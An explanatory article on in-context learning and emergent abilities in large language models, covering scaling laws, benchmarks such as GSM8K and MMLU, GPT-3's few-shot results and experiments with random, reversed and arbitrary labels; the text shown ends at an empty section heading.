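# In-context learning and emergent abilities in large language models

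## How language models are trained, prompted and scored

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to do a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. The term comes from the 2020 paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. In 2022, researchers proposed defining an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Some researchers doubt that in-context learning is learning at all, and others argue that emergent abilities only look sudden because of how people score the tests. To follow either dispute, a reader needs to know what a language model computes, what its training optimises, and how researchers turn its output into a score.

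### Predicting the next token

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Software first splits the text into tokens, such as common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and their data averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. Given a stretch of text, the model outputs, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For "the cat sat", it is the probability of "the", times that of "cat" after "the", times that of "sat" after "the cat".

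Generating text means running this prediction in a loop, as Xiao and Zhu explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2026). The model computes the probabilities of possible next tokens. The software then picks one (the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so the model's earlier output becomes part of its input. The same loop produces essays, translations and computer programs.

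The predictions come from a neural network, a very long calculation whose adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 had 175 billion. DeepSeek-V3, a later Chinese model, has 671 billion. Most large language models share a design called the Transformer, which is characterized by an operation called attention. At each position in the text, attention compares that position with the earlier ones, converts the strength of each match into an attention weight, and uses these weights to mix in information from the earlier positions. A name on the first page of a document can therefore affect the prediction of a word on the last page.

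### Training, fine-tuning and prompting

Training sets the model's parameters. Developers run the model on a huge body of text, compare its prediction at each position with the token that actually comes next, and adjust all the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text because it already contains the correct next tokens. Pre-training, the first and largest round of training, can use trillions of tokens.

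Fine-tuning continues the same process on a much smaller and more selective dataset, typically of instructions paired with good responses. Xiao and Zhu say these datasets usually have tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, sometimes fewer if the quality is high. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects persist in every later use of the model.

Prompting does not change a model's weights. The user writes some text and the model continues it. In an example from Xiao and Zhu, the prompt consists of the sentence "John seems happy today.", a question asking whether the sentence is grammatically correct, and the word "Answer:". If "Yes" is the most probable continuation, the model has in effect classified the sentence as grammatical, though no one built it for that task. With a different prompt, the same model will produce a Chinese translation. Most models now in public use have already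 been fine-tuned, so a good response may result partly from fine-tuning and partly from the prompt.

### Loss, and how it falls with scale

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, usually just called "the loss". For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token, measured in nats. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats. A probability of 0.9 gives 0.11 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. A model's loss is the average per-token loss over a large body of text, normally text that developers kept out of the training data. Lower is better, and zero would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8.

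Because the loss is an average of logarithms, it can be converted back into a typical probability. A loss of 1.39 nats means the model predicts about as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens every time.

Researchers compare models by scale, meaning the size of the training effort, and they measure it by the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) or the training compute (C). Compute is a count of floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions and multiplications. A simple rule connects the three measures:

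C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and their standard run took 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens in all, counting repeats. For a run of that length at the largest model size, the rule gives about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, and it has become the usual shorthand. For instance, *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) repeats it from a 2022 study of how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data.

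The main finding of Kaplan and colleagues was that loss falls with scale in a very regular way. They trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss followed a power law in each measure of scale as long as the other two were not holding the model back. For parameters the fitted law was:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

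Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Putting some sizes into the formula gives the following values.

| Parameters | Predicted loss (nats per token) | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.02 | 1.8% |
| 10 million | 3.37 | 3.4% |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 5.9% |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9.3% |

Each tenfold increase in model size lowers the loss by 16%, with no abrupt change at any particular size. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the points lie on a straight line. The exponents are small, though, so lowering the loss substantially takes very large increases in scale. The exponent for compute is about 0.05, so ten times the compute, used efficiently, lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute. The shape of the network mattered surprisingly little by comparison, and varying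 the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

The line cannot go on for ever. Nobody can predict every next word of a text, however good their model, so some loss must remain. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this, although their data showed no sign of levelling off. Later versions of the law include the floor explicitly, in the form

L = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

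where L∞ is the unavoidable part, the second term is the cost of having too few parameters, and the third is the cost of having too little data. How far to trust any such formula outside the range of the experiments behind it is less clear. Kaplan and colleagues said that they had no solid theoretical explanation for their laws, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still treats scaling laws as local empirical models, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

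The scaling laws also describe only the average loss over all kinds of text, so a model could go from failing at addition to being nearly perfect at it with barely any change in the loss curve. Suppose that one token in ten thousand is the answer to an addition problem, and that a smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 while a larger one gives it 0.99. The loss on those tokens drops from 4.61 nats to 0.01, but the overall average drops by less than 0.0005 nats. By comparison, doubling the size of a billion-parameter model lowers the average by about 0.12 nats.

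### Benchmarks

Researchers test particular skills with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions together with a metric, the rule that turns the model's outputs into a score. Three benchmarks come up repeatedly in work on emergent abilities.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic word problems, with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must work out how many each person gets (six). The problems take between two and eight steps, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. Only the final answer is scored, so a solution with seven correct steps and a mistake in the eighth gets no credit.

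MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 academic subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, and a small model that scores 26% is barely better than chance. The same score on GSM8K would show modest ability, because the model has to write the number itself.

BIG-Bench is a collection of hundreds of tasks. Researchers from many institutions contributed them, aiming to cover as wide a range of abilities as possible. This breadth made it a natural place to look for abilities that appear only in large models.

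Scores on GSM8K and MMLU have risen so much that results from 2020 to 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on GSM8K and extrapolated from their scores. They estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems. They called this extrapolation naive, and it assumed that a fine-tuned model would still make one attempt per problem, but the method changed. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that the best models were approaching the ceiling on both tests by April 2026. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that they now routinely exceed 90% on MMLU.

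Developers have started to leave these tests out of their announcements. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score in the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, though a company can omit a score for reasons other than saturation. Scores are also nearing the maximum on MMLU-Pro, the harder replacement, which offers ten options per question. In early 2026 the top 15 models all scored 87% or more on it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). There is no comparable current figure for BIG-Bench as a whole. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) excluded it from a study of 60 benchmarks because it lacked up-to-date results.

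High scores can also be misleading. Questions from popular tests end up in training data, and a model trained on them will score higher than its ability warrants. Some questions are also faulty. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that less than 2% of GSM8K problems are broken, while Stanford HAI gives an invalid-question rate of 42%. However, the chart behind the 42% figure plots "Precision@50", the share of faulty questions among the 50 that a statistical method flagged as most suspect. That is 21 questions in a test of about a thousand, which is in line with the original estimate, though there may be more outside the 50.

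The older experiments are no less useful for studying emergence, because they date from the years when small models failed and larger ones began to succeed. A test that every leading model nearly aces can no longer be used to find when an ability appeared. On some tasks in those years, scores stayed near zero or near guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then climbed steeply, while the loss of the same kind of model fell smoothly. Kaplan and colleagues had written in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

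## What GPT-3 meant by in-context learning

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used the term in-context learning for a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. To test whether this ability would improve with scale as steadily as loss did, they trained GPT-3, which was ten times as large as any earlier model of its kind.

### From GPT-2 to a definition

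In 2020, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands. Every new task needed a new dataset. A model trained on a narrow dataset can also learn accidental patterns in it, and then score better on the test than it would on the same task elsewhere. People can usually start a simple task without such a dataset, given only an instruction like "tell me if this sentence describes something happy or something sad".

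GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had shown that the text of a prompt could specify a task. It could translate a little between French and English, even though OpenAI had tried to filter non-English text out of its training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. But its results were mostly poor. It correctly answered 4% of the factual questions in a benchmark called Natural Questions. It scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a benchmark of conversations about a passage of text, which was more than 35 points behind the best fine-tuned systems as of 2020. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged and made the model over a hundred times larger.

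"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" bases its definition of in-context learning on meta-learning, or learning to learn, in which a slow outer loop of training produces a system that can pick up new tasks quickly in an inner loop. In a language model, the outer loop is pre-training and the inner loop is in-context learning, which takes place within the forward pass, the calculation that turns one sequence of tokens into predictions.

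The inner loop develops during training without anyone programming it. Suppose the training data include a page from a phrasebook, with English phrases on the left and French ones on the right. A model that uses the pattern in the first three lines will predict the fourth better, so training favours weights that detect such patterns. After training, a user can write a similar page as a prompt and leave the last line unfinished. The prompt changes only the intermediate numbers the model computes, not the weights, so it doesn't affect how the model responds to the next user.

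Earlier researchers had sometimes called this "zero-shot transfer", which Brown and colleagues found confusing because the prompt often contains examples. In a footnote, they said that their own terms, including "in-context learning", were meant to be "agnostic" about whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises one from its training.

### Zero-shot, one-shot, few-shot and fine-tuning

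Brown and colleagues distinguished four ways of giving a model a task. In their example, the model has to translate "cheese" into French. In the table below, a slash marks a new line, and the few-shot prompt has two more translation pairs than the one-shot prompt.

| Setting | Text the model receives | Change to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Translate English to French: / cheese => | None |
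| One-shot | Translate English to French: / sea otter => loutre de mer / cheese => | None |
| Few-shot | Translate English to French: / sea otter => loutre de mer / thank you => merci / goodbye => au revoir / cheese => | None |
| Fine-tuning | cheese => | Many small updates beforehand, on thousands of pairs like "sea otter => loutre de mer" |

A "shot" is a demonstration, a worked example placed in the prompt. For few-shot prompts, Brown and colleagues used as many as would fit into GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens, typically between 10 and 100. They treated one-shot as a separate setting because people often receive tasks as an explanation and a single example. Zero-shot is the most convenient setting but can be unfairly hard. Even a person asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" might not know what to put in the columns. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3,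 but they compared it with models that other people had fine-tuned.

The actual prompts did not always match the illustration. In the translation tests, the zero-shot prompt asked for a sentence's translation in a question, while the one-shot and few-shot prompts gave sentence pairs joined by an equals sign, with no instruction. The difference between a zero-shot and a few-shot score can therefore reflect the change of wording as well as the demonstrations. Few-shot prompting also had a small advantage on tasks with separate development questions, because Brown and colleagues tried several numbers of demonstrations on those questions and used the best number for the test.

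### What the experiments found

Brown and colleagues trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each. The models had 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. By the 6 × N × D rule, training compute ranged from about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the smallest to 3 × 10²³ for the largest. The last increase in size is a factor of 13, while the others are between about 1.7 and 2.8, so any improvement over that step will look steep in a list of scores.

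One test was a word puzzle unlikely to have appeared in the training data. Brown and colleagues took 10,000 common words and inserted a random punctuation mark or space between adjacent letters, so that "succession" became "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". The model had to restore the word. With 100 demonstrations, the 175-billion-parameter model restored 67% of the words, the 13-billion model 27%, the 1.3-billion model 4% and the smallest almost none. With one demonstration, the largest model restored 45% and the 13-billion model 7%. With none, the largest restored 8%.

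They also plotted scores against the number of demonstrations, with and without an instruction. Both the instruction and additional demonstrations improved scores, and the curves were steeper for larger models. They took the steeper curves as evidence that larger models make better use of what is in the prompt. The instruction was vague, though. It asked the model to unscramble the letters into a word, and the same sentence introduced four other puzzles, such as anagrams and words spelled backwards. Without a demonstration, the model had to work out from the string how the letters had been changed, which may partly explain why zero-shot scores were so low.

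Brown and colleagues averaged results on 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy, the percentage of answers that are right. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* plots the averages without giving their values, but its appendix lists every model's accuracy on 41 tasks, from which the averages are easy to calculate.

| Parameters | Average zero-shot accuracy | Average few-shot accuracy | Gap in points |
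|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 23% | 25% | 2 |
| 1.3 billion | 29% | 33% | 4 |
| 13 billion | 34% | 43% | 9 |
| 175 billion | 42% | 57% | 15 |

Both averages rise with model size, but the few-shot average rises faster. This widening gap is the paper's main evidence that larger models are better at in-context learning. Brown and colleagues warned against treating the average as a "rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself", and it does depend heavily on which tasks it includes. Fifteen of the 41 tasks are arithmetic problems and word puzzles that they devised themselves, and these account for about two thirds of the widening. Without them, the gap still grows from about 3 points at the smallest size to 9 at the largest.

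The pattern is less regular on individual tasks. TriviaQA is a set of quiz questions, which GPT-3 had to answer without consulting any text. It got 64.3% right zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The one-shot score matched that of the best fine-tuned system, which could also search 21 million documents for the answer. Scores rose smoothly with model size in all three settings, but the gap between zero-shot and few-shot narrowed from 16 points for the 13-billion-parameter model to 7 for the largest.

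Sixty-four solved quiz questions in a prompt can show a model what kind of answer is wanted, though not the answer to the next question. Results on the LAMBADA benchmark show how much this can matter. The task is to predict the last word of a passage. Without demonstrations, nothing in the prompt indicates that exactly one word is missing, so a model may produce a longer continuation that makes equally good sense. Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank questions and put several solved ones in the prompt. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76% to 86%, while the smallest model's fell from 43% to 22%. Every model did worse with one demonstration than with none, perhaps because one example is too few to make the pattern clear.

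GPT-3 had mixed results against fine-tuned models. On SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks, it scored 71.8 with 32 demonstrations per task. BERT-Large, a smaller model that had been a standard for fine-tuning, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples. The best fine-tuned model scored 89.0.

On three other benchmarks GPT-3 did badly:

- ANLI gives a passage and a statement, and asks whether the statement follows from the passage, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing scores about 33%. GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% few-shot on the three rounds of the test, and all the smaller models were close to chance.
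- RACE consists of multiple-choice questions from English exams in middle and high schools. On the high school part GPT-3 scored 45.5% with no demonstrations and 46.8% with ten, against 90.0% for the best fine-tuned model. On the middle school part the demonstrations made no difference.
- QuAC is a set of dialogues about a passage, scored by how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. GPT-3 reached 44.3 out of 100, and the best fine-tuned model 74.4.

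Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 was handicapped by processing text from left to right when a task involved comparing two passages, or going back over a long one before giving a short answer. They did not test this by training a model of another design at the same size.

A high score could also come from test questions that were already in the training data. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove them, but a bug in their filter left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They rescored each benchmark using only questions that were certainly not in the training data, and most results hardly changed. They marked two exceptions in their tables: Winograd, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. Neither matters much to the case for in-context learning, since demonstrations made little difference to GPT-3's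 scores on either.

Brown and colleagues found "relatively smooth scaling" with model size for most tasks in all three settings. One exception was three-digit addition, where few-shot accuracy rose from 8% to 80% between the two largest models. Small models could already learn in context to a slight degree, and the paper's definition of in-context learning doesn't require the ability to appear suddenly or to be absent from small models. Later authors have sometimes been less clear about this. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes in-context learning as "known to be emergent" in a sentence that ends with a citation to the GPT-3 paper.

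### Falling loss at later tokens

Some researchers use the same term for something they can measure without choosing any tasks. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, start from the fact that tokens late in a text are easier to predict than tokens near the beginning, because the model has more to go on. They call this drop in loss in-context learning, and they trace the idea to the 2020 scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues. Their score is

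in-context learning score = L₅₀₀ − L₅₀

where L₅₀₀ is the average loss on the 500th token of a text and L₅₀ the average loss on the 50th. If the loss were 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th, the score would be −0.5, which means that the typical probability of the correct token had gone up by about 65%. A more negative score is better.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary. Their models had a context of 512 tokens, so the 500th token is near the end. By the 50th, a reader can usually tell what language a text is in and what kind of document it is, so the score leaves out the easy gains from working this out. They reached the same conclusions using other positions.

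Researchers who study how models change during training still use scores of this kind, sometimes in modified form. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) keeps the 500th and 50th tokens and averages over 100,000 texts. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares stretches of text instead of single tokens, with positions 40 to 60 as the early stretch and later stretches ending as late as position 4,096. It also reverses the sign so that a positive score is better, which makes it easy to misread numbers from different papers.

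The token-position score is appealing because it is general, requiring no benchmark, prompt format or decision about which tasks matter. But Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that it does not isolate any particular behaviour. Late tokens may be easier to predict because names recur, because the topic is clear by then, or because the text is a list and the model has picked up its pattern. A model could score well by keeping track of names and still be poor at translating from demonstrations.

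Using a difference as a measure has another problem. A model with a loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th gets the same score as one with losses of 2.4 and 1.9, although the second model predicts better at both. That is reasonable if the aim is to separate the use of context from general quality. But a model that got worse at the 50th token and stayed the same at the 500th would also appear to have improved at in-context learning.

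### How far the term can stretch

In most experiments on in-context learning, the prompt is a list of inputs with their outputs, followed by a new input. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) regard this as a small part of the subject and propose that any kind of sequence in which the context "non-trivially decreases loss on subsequent predictions" produces some form of in-context learning.

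They make this precise by comparing two ideal predictors. One sees everything in the sequence so far, o₁ to oₜ. The other sees only the current item oₜ and its position t. Context matters when the first has a lower expected loss:

E[loss given o₁, …, oₜ] < E[loss given oₜ and t]

(The inequality is reversed in the paper, which must be a slip, since the paper treats lower loss as better.) The position is included to rule out trivial cases. A model that always produces the same sequence needs its current position in that sequence, but it has nothing to learn from what came before.

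Many abilities pass this test. To predict "feed" rather than "feeds" in "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", a model has to match the verb to the plural "boys" and not to the nearer, singular "Fred". Language models could do this in the early 1990s. Other examples are deciding whether "bank" means a riverside or a business, following an instruction, continuing a series of numbers, and improving at mathematics after seeing other problems without their solutions.

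Lampinen and colleagues address the objection that a term this broad may be empty. They expect most people to agree that a model has learned something if a prompt defines a word it has never seen and it then uses the definition to answer questions correctly. They argue that working out who "she" is in a story about unfamiliar people is a small step from this. They also group these abilities together for a practical reason. The mechanisms a model develops for simple cases may be reused in harder ones or interfere with them, and researchers who look only at lists of inputs and outputs would miss this.

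The practical reason is more persuasive than the small step, because further steps like it could extend the term to nearly everything a language model does. The choice of definition also matters to the dispute over emergence. Lampinen and colleagues accept that even n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short word sequences, show basic forms of in-context adaptation. If n-gram models have an ability, small neural networks must have it too, so in-context learning in the broad sense is not an emergent ability under the 2022 definition. Translating from five demonstrations might be emergent, depending on how scores change with model size.

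Use of the term has continued to broaden. Stanford University course notes treat in-context learning as another name for prompting, even when the prompt contains no examples. Behrouz and colleagues go much further, arguing that pre-training is a form of in-context learning in which the context is the entire training set and the model compresses it into its weights. This view drops the only condition that GPT-3's definition and the token-position score share, which is that the weights stay fixed. It also makes the outer loop an example of the inner one.

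### Three borderline cases

These definitions differ more on some examples than on others. The zero-shot prompt from the table, an instruction to translate "cheese" with no demonstration, counts as in-context learning for Brown and colleagues, whose definition allows "a natural language instruction and/or a few demonstrations". It also counts for Lampinen and colleagues. They cite a 2021 experiment in which introducing the text as the work of a masterful French translator worked better than simple few-shot prompts, so it would be odd to call only the demonstrations in-context learning. The token-position score would miss this example in practice because the prompt ends long before the 50th token.

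However, Brown and colleagues did not keep to their own definition. GPT-3 scored 88.3% zero-shot, 89.7% one-shot and 88.6% few-shot on the Winograd puzzles, and they reported "no clear in-context learning". Under their definition, all three scores were results of in-context learning. They meant that demonstrations had not clearly improved the score. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot averages also measures in-context learning in this narrower sense. A model that became very good at following instructions would narrow the gap, and so would seem to be getting worse at in-context learning when it only needed examples less.

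Suppose a model receives the first half of a ghost story and continues it in the same voice. This is a central case of in-context learning by the token-position score, because a model that has picked up the style predicts the later words better. It also fits the broad definition. It is doubtful under GPT-3's definition, because the prompt contains no instruction and no part marked as an example. One of Brown and colleagues' experiments is close to the boundary of that definition. When they gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a news article to continue, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies. They solved the problem by putting three complete articles in the prompt to demonstrate the style, followed by the title and subtitle of the article they wanted.

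The last case is a fact that the model looks up in its prompt. For example, a notice says that a museum's lift is out of order until Thursday, and a question below it asks when the lift will be working. Lampinen and colleagues would count this as in-context learning, since their simplest example is a model that stores an item and reproduces it later. Olsson and colleagues would too, to the extent that the notice makes the answer easier to predict. In GPT-3's terms, the notice is part of the question. The CoQA benchmark has the same form, since the prompt includes the passage even in the zero-shot setting, where GPT-3 scored 81.5. The task is to find the fact, and the model picks up that task from the question and any solved examples before it.

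Looking up a fact and learning a task can be hard to separate, though. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 made-up words with their definitions and asked it to use each in a sentence, after one or more examples with other words. When told that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about a narrator who loved to play one at home, a present from an uncle. The examples showed the task and the definition supplied a fact, but GPT-3 had to do more than repeat the definition to write that sentence. Lampinen and colleagues think the interesting question about any case of in-context learning is how far it generalises. They want researchers to test whether the model can take in something new, cope when the same information comes in another form, and apply what it has taken in to a different problem. For example, a model that advises a visitor in a wheelchair to come on Friday has generalised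 further from the notice than one that can only answer "Thursday".

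## Whether in-context learning is learning

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it encountered in training. Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled review. The model might use the reviews and the two words to identify the task as sentiment classification, which it can already do, and ignore which label goes with which review. Researchers call this task recognition. Alternatively, it might work out the rule from the pairs of reviews and labels, which is called task learning. In that case, it could also follow a rule it had not encountered in training.

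Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish recognition from learning by the information the model uses. Under pure recognition, the model's prediction depends on the inputs and the labels but not on how they are paired, so shuffling the labels among the demonstrations would not change it.

The evidence is hard to interpret because small changes in an experiment can reverse its result. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, still describes in-context learning as "poorly understood" and says that experimental studies often reach contradictory conclusions for this reason.

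### The Bayesian account

The best-known theory of task recognition is from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). Most documents keep to one subject and form, so a model predicts the next token better if it infers what kind of document the text comes from. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Xie and colleagues call whatever stays constant through a document its concept. They argue that a model given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was" likewise infers the concept that the sentences share, and so continues with "Polish".

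In their theory, the model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it knows:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

(The paper has an integral instead of the sum because concepts may vary continuously.) The last factor is the posterior, the probability of a concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to how common the concept was in training multiplied by the probability of the prompt given the concept.

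Suppose a model can do only two tasks, naming a person's nationality and naming their occupation. Before any demonstration, it gives the nationality task a probability of 20%. Each demonstration is ten times as probable under the nationality task as under the occupation task. The model gives "Polish" a probability of 60% if the task is nationality and 2% if it is occupation.

| Demonstrations | Probability that the task is nationality | Probability of "Polish" |
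|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 14% |
| 1 | 71% | 43% |
| 2 | 96% | 58% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 60% |

Two demonstrations are nearly enough. Adding more cannot raise the probability above 60%, because the model's information about Marie Curie comes from its training.

Prompts differ from ordinary text, because biographies seldom jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still succeed for text generated by hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between unobserved states. As demonstrations accumulate, the prediction becomes as good as possible, provided that each one adds more evidence about the concept than the unusual format removes. They also trained small networks on artificial text of this kind, and in-context accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations.

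The proof assumes that the model has fitted its training data perfectly and that the task in the prompt is one of the concepts behind that data, so it doesn't cover new tasks. It also doesn't explain the paper's own finding that larger networks did better at in-context learning than smaller ones with the same training loss.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, reached a similar conclusion from learning theory. They proved that a model trained on a mixture of tasks can pick up any of them from a limited number of examples, and concluded that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". But the theorem covers only tasks already in the mixture, so the model only had to identify the right one.

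The Bayesian account can be compatible with learning, depending on the family of concepts. Choosing between nationality and occupation is recognition. But if the family contains every straight line through the origin, choosing the one that fits the examples is regression, which few people would deny is learning.

### Random labels

If models use demonstrations only to recognise the task, wrong labels should do little harm. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion. It used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but only six for the two largest models. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, with either the correct labels or labels drawn at random from the task's set. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification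 and 1.7 in multiple choice. Most of the advantage over a prompt with no demonstrations remained.

Even when every label in the demonstrations was wrong, performance often fell only slightly. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice questions, but its classification score fell by nearly 10%.

Other features of the demonstrations mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with sentences from unrelated text, scores usually fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the input. Listing inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, gave about the same scores as no demonstrations. The demonstrations apparently helped by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are allowed and how the two are laid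 out.

Min and colleagues concluded that language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means picking up the correspondence between inputs and labels. They would accept that models learn in a broader sense, which includes adapting to the inputs, the labels and the format. They also suggested that in-context learning may fail on any task whose input-label correspondence the model did not already learn in training.

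Some effects were larger than their averages suggest, and on a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues also acknowledge a later experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which reversed labels substantially lowered classification scores. Random labels are a weak test of the conclusion because they contain no rule. Even a model that could learn a rule from its prompt would have none to learn, and could do no better than rely on what it already knew.

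### Reversed and arbitrary labels

Reversed labels do follow a rule, but it contradicts what the model learned in training. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) swapped the labels in the demonstrations for six two-class tasks, so that a positive film review was labelled "negative", but left the test answers unchanged. A model that kept using the original labels would get its usual score, while one that adopted the swapped labels would score below 50%.

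Small models mostly relied on what they had learned in training, and their accuracy often stayed above guessing even when every label in the demonstrations was reversed. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's successors to GPT-3, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%; perfectly following the reversed rule would have given 9.7%. The lowest score among Google's PaLM models, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, was 31%. GPT-3's accuracy fell no further than about the level of guessing, and its prior knowledge and the demonstrations seem to have cancelled each other out.

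Wei and colleagues conclude that overriding prior knowledge is an ability of large models. Their evidence that size is the cause is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They class the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as a "small" model because it behaved like one, which is circular. Text-davinci-002 was not simply a bigger GPT-3, and OpenAI has not published its size. The PaLM comparison is cleaner because those models differ only in size, but it includes just three of them. Fine-tuning also made a difference, since versions of PaLM fine-tuned to follow instructions never scored below chance, whatever their size.

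In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which are unrelated to the task. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models did no better than guessing, while the largest did well. But on four of the seven tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews, even small models beat guessing. Instruction tuning, which had made models worse at accepting reversed labels, made them better at learning these arbitrary ones and raised the smallest PaLM's score by 9.6 points.

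Pan and colleagues measured recognition and learning side by side. They gave models from three families, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, 16 classification datasets with three kinds of label:

- Correct labels, which allow both recognition and learning.
- Random labels, which leave only recognition.
- Numbers in place of the labels, assigned afresh for each prompt, with no wording that hinted at the task. A model can get these right only by using the pairs.

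With random labels, scores hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model they used beat guessing by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. When arbitrary numbers replaced the labels, scores rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. At 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta did as well with the numbers as with the real labels. This explains much of the disagreement, because most of Min and colleagues' experiments used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer and 16 demonstrations, a range in which recognition accounts for most of the performance.

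The largest GPT-3 could therefore learn from demonstrations that 0 means "negative", but not to label a good review "negative". This is roughly what the Bayesian account predicts, since an arbitrary number has no established meaning for the demonstrations to outweigh.

Pan and colleagues admit that task learning in their sense might be an advanced form of recognition. The model may recognise the distinction between good and bad reviews, which it learned in training, and only have to infer which number stands for which. A clearer test would use a rule that was not in the training data in any form, but that is very hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet.

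### Learning a function from examples

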